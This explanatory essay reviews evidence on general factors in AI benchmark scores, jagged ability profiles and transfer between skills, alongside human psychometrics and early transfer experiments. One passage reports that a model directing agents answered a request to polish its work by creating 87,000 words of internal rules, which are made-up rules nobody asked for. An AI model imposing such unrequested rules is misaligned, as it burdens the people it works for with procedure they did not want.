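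Researchers often cannot distinguish these explanations using scores from a single round of testing. The last simulated population is statistically equivalent to a model with one common factor and equal loadings. Some other versions of mutualism, such as one in which each ability helps the next in a circle, do not match any factor model, but nobody knows in advance which version to look for. Mutualism also does not require every ability to help every other. The positive manifold remained when van der Maas and colleagues made about a fifth of the links harmful. Two abilities can therefore be positively correlated even if growth in one directly holds back the other.

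Test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18. This fits a model where abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as gains in one lead to gains in others. But it is also compatible with a common cause, because tests for infants measure rather different things from tests for adults. A better test would be to change one ability and see whether the others change.

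### General factors in AI models

The same analysis works for language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of intelligence tests. A benchmark is a standard set of problems that developers use to compare their models. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were minor variants of others, so the researchers reduced the sample to 591 and compared scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, reasoning and knowledge.

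All 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, and a mixture of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.96. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but they found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

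Differences between the tests could explain most of why ability appears more general in models than in people. Measurement error lowers correlations, and human tests have more of it. Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of 0.97 for the model tests. For human tests, they give 0.88 in the manual of a major intelligence test and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The model tests also didn't cover spatial ability, so the fairest comparison is with human verbal tests, where the average correlation is 0.55 to 0.60. Dividing the correlations by the reliability roughly corrects for measurement error. The result is about 0.75 for models and between 0.65 and 0.74 for people on verbal tests, depending on which reliability figure is right.

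The tests also had a lot in common. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so a model that handles the format poorly could lose marks on all nine. The researchers also dropped some questions that strong models were no more likely than weak ones to answer correctly. This is normal in test design, but it tends to make the remaining scores correlate.

Later studies with newer models found a general factor at least as strong. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. They also adapted a test of abstract reasoning in which the model completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with the models' average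 on standard benchmarks. This version may measure an ability outside the general factor, but only ten models took it, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether benchmarks of paid work differ from exam questions. The data were July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional tasks or multi-step work with software tools. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores, and these four benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

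Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden benchmark, and three factors explained 81%, so a single number missed some of the information. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, but these methods fitted the data less well. All these predictions rest on correlations, so they are not evidence of transfer.

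Tests of creativity give a similar result. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks and combined the scores into six fields, including humour, storytelling and science. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation. They also compared people and models on the same five tasks and found that creativity was more general in the models. This is better evidence of a difference than a comparison of unrelated tests.

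| Study | Sample | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 models | 6 creative fields | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

These percentages depend on the method of analysis and the choice of tests, so they don't rank the groups of models by how general they are. Ilić and Gignac's 66% comes from a factor analysis that attributed part of the variation to the narrower group of reading and knowledge tests. The first principal component of their data would capture at least 75%, which is close to Zhu's figure. Using few tests also raises the percentage, as does averaging many tasks into one score, which reduces noise.

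Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ranked models on each of 15 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another only a little better when the two are of the same kind. Some of the correlations are based on only five models, though.

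Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, partly because it includes those benchmarks. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index poorly predicts a model's score on at least one benchmark.

### Size, release date and shared data

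Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old, weak models with new, strong ones. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 in mathematics and 30 and 20 in law, and two from 2025 score 70 and 80 in mathematics and 80 and 70 in law. Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, and the correlation is −1. Across all four models, it is +0.92.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will show high correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One benchmark in its collection has results for models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024. The second could easily appear more distinctive just because the models tested on it are more alike.

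Model size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of weights, and most of the improvement occurred below about 10 billion weights. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often little more than proxies for size. He proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. It predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than statistical models that treat abilities as whatever best summarises the scores.

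If Kearns is right, network size is a common cause in Spearman's sense, except that its identity is known. Training a network on more mathematics problems doesn't make it larger, so a general factor that mostly reflects size would give no reason to expect mathematics training to help with law.

Three studies have estimated how much of the agreement remains after adjusting for size or release date. The figures for Kearns come from Zhu's summary.

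| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The adjustments lower the figures but come nowhere near removing the general factor. Zhu's estimate of a 14.9 percentage point fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. The adjustments may also remove too much. If models released in 2025 are better at law because developers gave them better mathematics training, that improvement is part of the trend over time, so removing the trend also removes real transfer.

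Neither adjustment corrects for shared training data. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. If one developer adds an archive that contains both algebra lessons and court judgments, its model may improve in both subjects, with each improvement coming from a different part of the archive. Many models on public sites are also further-trained versions of the same few pretrained models and inherit their strengths and weaknesses, so the 591 models are not independent cases.

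The choice of benchmarks also affects how strongly scores correlate. Developers know which benchmarks their customers look at and work on all of them, which makes the scores rise together. The choice may also weaken the correlation, because people pay attention to benchmarks on which the best models do poorly.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed as developers have changed their methods. He collected published scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and difficult science questions. The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03.

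Such a list can be summarised by its effective dimensionality, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and 5 if all five components are equally large. Here the sum is 5.03 and the sum of squares is 20.39, so the effective dimensionality is 25.30 / 20.39, or about 1.24. The five benchmarks therefore gave little more information about how these models differ than a single number would.

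Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out the science questions. The last period began with the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
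| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 into 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% could mean that developers have begun to specialise, so that models good at long chains of reasoning are no longer the ones with the broadest knowledge. Krakauer suggests something like this, though he says that the last period has too few models to confirm a second factor. Four models provide almost no evidence either way. Even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would capture around 60% of the variation on average, because the scores of four models can vary along at most three dimensions. The models in the last period were also all fairly strong, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations even without specialisation.

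When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, keeping the earlier ones in the sample, the first component always captured more than 90% of the variance and ended at 93%. Zhu's figure of 79.4% comes from July 2026, well after reasoning models became common. The benchmarks and the ages of the models differed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but Zhu's result is hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse of the general factor.

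Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation also has a problem. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had been hiding. But removing a general factor with nearly equal loadings from five tests is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25 even if those scores are pure noise. Competition mathematics and hard science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and programming (0.53), which hints at two narrower groups of abilities.

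### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the general factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

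Gains in two subjects can be perfectly correlated without any transfer if companies that spend more on training in one subject also spend more on the other. Suppose three companies spend 1, 2 and 3 million dollars on mathematics training and the same amounts on law training, and each million adds 10 points in the subject it funds and nothing in the other. The three models gain 10, 20 and 30 points in mathematics and the same in law, so the gains have a correlation of 1. If one company moved its law budget to mathematics, its law gain would disappear.

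Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its own data. The first principal component captured about half of the variation, less than in the other studies. Epoch AI's benchmarks were broader than most and included tests on video and on operating a computer. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at long tasks with software tools from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

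Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and its models were not also exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is what one would expect if each ability has to be trained separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and it is also compatible with training in coding helping a little with mathematics, but less than training in mathematics would. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since there would be less reason to buy separate data for each industry if all abilities depended on one general capability. But a company might buy such data even if transfer were considerable, because direct training was faster.

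Models could keep improving at everything in either world, but in the contingent world they would do so only as long as developers could afford each improvement. Any field that nobody funded would stay behind.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that was not in their training and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. If they did, that would be evidence against the contingent explanation, because no developer would have spent money on that ability. The test would not show which part of the training had helped, and outsiders rarely know what a model's training contained. A result like the 0.09 for picture patterns would support the contingent explanation if it held up with many more models.

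Correlations can also miss real transfer. Suppose every developer adds the same mathematics course to its training, and the course raises every model's law score by 5 points. The correlation between mathematics and law scores stays the same, because adding 5 to every law score does not change the differences between models. A developer could detect this gain by training one copy of a model with the course and another without it, but comparing models that were all trained on the course would not reveal it.

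## How ability profiles are described, in people and in current AI systems

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it does not show weaknesses they all share. If every language model forgot its conversations overnight, the correlations between benchmarks would be just as high. To find such a weakness, researchers use an ability profile, which lists a person's or system's level in each of many abilities.

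### What an average hides

Suppose two AI systems take tests of five abilities, with each score expressed as a percentile among skilled adults. One has a flat profile, scoring 50 on every test. The other has a peaked profile, scoring 90 in mathematics and 40 on everything else. Both average 50, but the peaked system would help a mathematician much more, and an office that needed some of each ability would prefer the flat one. A simple measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of a system's five scores, which is 0 for the flat system and 20 for the peaked one.

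Suppose the developer trains the peaked system further and its average rises to 51. At least three different changes would produce that average.

| What changed | Mathematics | Each other ability | Average | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Only the peak rose | 95 | 40 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the base rose | 90 | 41.25 | 51 | 19.5 |
| Both rose | 91 | 41 | 51 | 20 |

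If the extra training was all in mathematics, the highest score in the profile, and only that score rose, the training did not improve the other abilities. If every score rose by one point, the other abilities gained as much as mathematics did. If every score except mathematics rose, the result would be odd enough to warrant looking for another cause.

A profile from a single date can't show whether training in one domain raised scores in others. A system that peaks in mathematics and scores 40 elsewhere may have scored 40 before its mathematics training, or that training may have raised those scores from 30. So a profile can be uneven even after a lot of transfer, and it can be flat without any if the developer trained each ability separately.

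### Profiles in people

Psychologists most often map human abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises its three layers. The general factor is at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and speed. One version lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities. Like the general factor, the hierarchy summarises correlations, not the effects of practice.

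Some people are stronger in one ability than another, which psychologists call ability tilt. In 2007, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow published a study of 2,409 people who had been in the top 1% of ability in early adolescence, when they took the SAT, an American university entrance test. The sum of a person's mathematics and verbal scores helped predict how much they would achieve over the next 25 years, and the difference between the scores helped predict the field. People who were stronger in mathematics were more likely to obtain patents, while those with stronger verbal scores were more likely to publish novels.

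Tilt can arise without a trade-off between abilities. If mathematics and verbal scores correlate 0.5, people who score 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics will average about 1.5 above the mean verbally, and only about 4% of them will reach 3 verbally. Anyone chosen for one extraordinary ability will therefore usually look lopsided. The same is true of a language model known mainly for its most impressive result.

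Researchers disagree about whether highly able people have more uneven abilities than others. In 1927 Spearman reported that correlations among 12 tests averaged about 0.47 for ordinary children and 0.78 for children with intellectual disabilities. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found a similar pattern in 1989, with correlations roughly twice as high in the least able group as in the most able. One explanation, from process overlap theory, is that once someone's attention control is good enough for most tests, their scores depend more on separate skills.

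Critics reply that the tests themselves can produce this pattern. If a test is too easy for the most able people, many of them get full marks, so it can't rank them and its correlations with other tests fall. A narrower spread of ability in a sample also lowers correlations. If two tests correlate 0.49 because both depend on a general ability, they correlate only about 0.26 among people in the top half of that ability, and the same in the bottom half. The narrow range alone therefore doesn't create a difference between the halves, but comparing a narrow sample with a wide one is misleading.

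Savants, people with a developmental disability or brain injury who have one remarkable skill, have the most extreme peaks in ability. The skill is most often in music, drawing, arithmetic or naming the weekday of any date. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, could recall the contents of thousands of books but had trouble buttoning his clothes. Savants show that someone can have an exceptional skill without strong abilities in other areas. They are weaker evidence that practicing one skill fails to improve others, because the disability that keeps their other abilities low may also block transfer that would happen in other people.

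### The jagged frontier and other terms for AI profiles

The usual name for uneven ability profiles in AI, the "jagged frontier", comes from a 2023 experiment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that the researchers thought the model could handle, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, consultants with access completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

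Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these tasks a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Ethan Mollick, a co-author who teaches at the Wharton School, says in Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick* that the term means AI is good at things one would expect it to be bad at, and vice versa. The experiment measured how well people worked with the model, so some of the drop in performance on the business problem may have come from consultants trusting it too much. The experiment also included only one task beyond the frontier, so it provides little evidence about the frontier's shape.

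In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for language models that could solve hard mathematics problems yet fail to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. He contrasted them with people, whose abilities he thought mostly improve together from birth to adulthood. By April 2025 Mollick was describing the best models as "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with many competing definitions), in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Mollick meant that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that often only a human expert could tell where to trust them.

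Other researchers wanted something they could measure, and in 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on two dimensions. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions of performance, or depth, as how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality, or breadth, as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

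Under this scheme, the two invented systems get different ratings despite having the same average. The flat system is Competent and general. The peaked system is a narrow Expert in mathematics but is not generally Competent, because it is below the 50th percentile on four of the five tests. However, a system that is competent on half of all tasks gets the same "narrow" label as one that can only play Go. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who replace "narrow" and "general" with five degrees of generality.

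*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and awards up to 10 points for each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
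| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but the table shows how a total can hide uneven progress. The total more than doubled while three abilities did not change. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points, so the profile did not get flatter. The gains in the other seven abilities aren't evidence of transfer. Hearing, for instance, went from 0 to 6, and the obvious explanation is that OpenAI built a system that accepts sound.

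Adding up the ten scores also lets a strength make up for a missing ability, which is why *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the total. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root. It gives the invented flat system 50 and the peaked system 47, but it gives GPT-5 zero because GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. That seems too harsh on a system with full marks in mathematics, but it fits the definition, which requires a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a jagged profile fails that requirement however high its peaks are.

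Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. If so, a profile may look even only because nobody has tested the weaker abilities.

### Profiles in late 2026

The most detailed descriptions of current profiles come from people who use the systems for real work. Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), he says it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He notes that developers have concentrated on code and video, so he also tried it on other tasks.

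Mollick asked the model for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted the plan, but he didn't test whether the model could run the business. The model also reconstructed a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors. It then wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

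The model's weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game in which the user rang bells. It fixed the course's problems within minutes once Mollick pointed them out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself. The research paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything.

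*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes another of Mollick's trials, in which Fable 5.2 directed a group of AI agents that built 3D worlds. The agents made 328 worlds of mixed quality in two days, and Mollick told the model to stop building and polish the ones it had. Within days, Fable 5.2 had set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules to manage the polishing.

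These are one professor's impressions of tasks he chose himself, but they suggest that a low point in a profile may be a skill used in several fields rather than a whole field. Fable 5.2 was bad at knowing when a piece of work was finished, which matters in both literature and economics, though it was not bad at either field overall. A profile with one score for each field would show two moderate scores but not the shared weakness behind them.

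In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar weakness in a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says is very good at extremely hard problems and very bad at working out what the user wanted. He found that the leading models tied at 62 on a popular index that averages many benchmarks, once Fable 5.2 was set below its maximum effort. This is an example of equal averages with different profiles, although his description of Astra rests on user reports and his own experience.

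A profile can also change without further training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model Mowshowitz described, with two harnesses, the software that passes a model information, carries out its moves and manages what it can see of its earlier attempts.

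| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The other 37 points came from different software, so some of the apparent lack of ability came from having no way to keep track of the game. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is more relevant to transfer, because the games test how well a player learns something unfamiliar. But outsiders can't tell whether that rise reflects a general gain in learning or practice at this kind of puzzle unless they know whether developers trained their models on similar games.

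### Four scales instead of one

People and models are hard to put on a single scale, because that would require whoever does better on one test to do better on all of them, apart from chance. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, skilled adults without specialist training score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model scores about 95%. But on abstract visual puzzles, most people get nearly everything right and many models do badly.

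In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and scored every group and AI model on four scales. In their statistical model, a result on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the four scores, and the weights differ between benchmarks. They named each scale after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

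| Scale | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long tasks done with software | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unclear, because nobody has run them on the newest models |

Four scales predicted withheld results much better than one scale did. This is good evidence against a single ranking of people and models, but weaker evidence for these particular four abilities. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption, that experts are at least as good as generalists on every scale, rules out some of the unevenness in people that one might want to measure. Even with these assumptions,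 four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average adults at abstract puzzles.

### Whether checkable fields pull the rest up

AI systems have improved fastest at mathematics and programming. In November 2025, Karpathy argued that a neural network can become very good at a task if it can practise it (quoted in Willison, 2025). To practise, the network must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward. Writing a program that can be tested automatically meets all three conditions, but devising a business strategy meets none of them very well. Karpathy thinks networks can improve at tasks without an automatic check only through imitation or by generalising from other training. He concludes that this difference makes progress jagged (quoted in O'Reilly). In a later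 summary, reposted by xskill, he added that the ability profile also depends on which tasks developers choose to train.

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) makes a related argument about simulations. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in a simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Other researchers had much more trouble teaching a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail. Unlike a floor, a hammer moves in the hand, and if the simulation gets the forces slightly wrong, the robot learns a technique that fails with a real hammer. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

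Lee thinks there is almost no gap between training and work in programming and mathematics. A programming language follows the same precise rules in both, and computers can check mathematical proofs written in a language called Lean. But lawyers and salespeople have to deal with people, whom nobody can simulate well. He therefore doubts that AI will disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028 the way it has disrupted programming.

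If gains from training on mathematics and code spread strongly to everything else, it wouldn't matter much that nobody can simulate a client. Slow progress in law would therefore be evidence that the spread is weak. But much of Lee's evidence is about AI's effect on professions, which also depends on regulation, liability and habit. A model could get much better at legal reasoning long before law firms changed how they work.

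Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is more optimistic. It claims that every capability the company can measure, including ones that feel "squishier", has so far followed the same curve. Its examples include code quality and success on open-ended tasks. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives the success rates behind part of this claim, from people's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

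| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

Gains were largest on the open-ended tasks, but these were still tasks for a programming tool. In one, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs kept crashing. Nobody told it where to look, but it could tell whether a fix worked. The table is evidence that gains extend from precise programming tasks to vague ones, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they extend to contracts or poetry. A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, so the numbers may partly reflect that model's preferences.

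Anthropic also has some evidence about judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The 13-point rise is only about twice its standard error, assuming the two results are independent, and all the decisions were about AI research. Anthropic says that a large gap remains in choosing which goals to pursue.

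The philosopher Toby Ord replies that other tasks gain less. He and Anthropic could both be right about a particular year if, for example, success at coding and success at negotiation followed the same S-shaped curve, with negotiation two years behind.

| Year | Coding | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 88% |

In the first year, coding gains 38 points and negotiation gains 10, which fits Ord's reply. In the second year it is the other way round, and over the whole period the curves have the same shape, as Anthropic claims. The real disagreement is whether negotiation will follow the curve or level off at, say, 20%. The data at the end of the first year would look much the same in either case.

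Results outside programming give Anthropic some support. In March 2026, Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* plotted scores on four varied tests, all of which had risen quickly. One was GDPval, in which experts from various industries compare a model's work with that of experienced professionals. They rated the latest models' work as good as or better than the professionals' 82% of the time. GDPval tasks aren't graded automatically, but developers can train models to please expert judges. The other three tests consist of questions or puzzles, most of them with definite answers.

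The gains in robot control are more surprising. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 is substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. These gains look more like transfer than any of the rising curves do. But a model with no training on unscrewing a bottle cap may still have had plenty on other robot tasks, and the announcement does not identify which part of the training helped.

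Even if every field followed the same curve, gains in mathematics and code would not necessarily be causing the gains in other fields, since the same curves would appear in Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

### People as the yardstick

Some of the jaggedness in AI ability profiles may come from comparing them with people's. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division and can do nothing but arithmetic, which surprises nobody because people don't expect it to have a human profile. People's abilities might look just as uneven if they were measured against a machine's. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd, which took computer scientists decades to automate, but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads.

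In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each solution listed a randomly scrambled board followed by the moves that solved it. The trained model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

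A person would find the nearly finished board the easiest of all, but for the model it was very unusual. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Much of the jaggedness disappears when boards are ranked by how common they were in the training data, because the model does well on common boards and badly on rare ones.

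This only partly supports the objection. The number of moves to the solution does not depend on what people find easy. Every solution in the training data also passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had learned to make the last move after many others, but it could not do so when the puzzle started from that same position. This is a failure of transfer between two versions of one task, however difficulty is measured.

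Comparing models only with one another also leaves out human performance, and Epoch AI's comparison of Claude with OpenAI's models found hints of some unevenness too. Human performance is still the natural standard for an employer deciding which parts of a job to hand over to AI, since employers designed most jobs around what people can do. It matters less for studying transfer, because whether mathematics training has raised a model's score in contract reading does not depend on how well a lawyer would have done.

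## Laboratory experiments on transfer and on learning to learn

Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since around 1900, usually with small groups and short training. Machine learning researchers now run similar experiments on neural networks.

### Areas, weights and underwater targets

*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) reports an experiment in which six people estimated the areas of pieces of paper. Some pieces were rectangles of nearly the same shape, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size. The six then practised on more rectangles, making a thousand or more guesses and checking the true area after each one. Afterwards they judged the original pieces again without seeing the answers.

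The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of their error before it, so a figure above 100% means they got worse.

| Person | Rectangles like those in training | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

One participant, Be., accounted for almost all of the average gain on other shapes. For the other five, the average error on those shapes stayed at about 16 square centimetres after training, although their error on the rectangles fell from 12.5 to 7.3. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that Be. had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had begun to correct for it, a correction that works as well for circles as for rectangles.

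In the second part of the work, Thorndike and Woodworth found similar differences between people when they judged weights and lengths. W. practised on a set of weights until his average error had halved, and his error on everyday objects such as a cup and a pack of cards fell from 47 to 18 grams. T. practised twice as much, but his error on the same objects fell only from 22.6 to 19.9 grams, and five of his eight judgements got worse. W. also learned to judge lines of up to an inch and a half, and then did worse than before on lines of 6 to 12 inches.

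Some of the gains had little to do with improved perception. A woman called N. mostly needed an idea of how big a square centimetre is. After she looked at four sample areas for two minutes, her average error on four small shapes fell from 22.7 to 8.8 square centimetres. Twenty-eight rounds of training reduced it only to 6.0.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". That is a broad conclusion to draw from so few people. They also had no control group, so retest gains probably made the training look more effective than it was.

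Judd's experiment with underwater targets supported the rival theory that principles transfer, but it is even harder to assess because he didn't report how many boys took part or how large their errors were.

In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment, in which 90 boys of about 14 shot at an underwater target. They used an air gun because darts bounced off the water. One group got no explanation, a second read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account with an added sentence about how deeper water shifts the image further. The table shows how many shots the boys needed to hit the target reliably.

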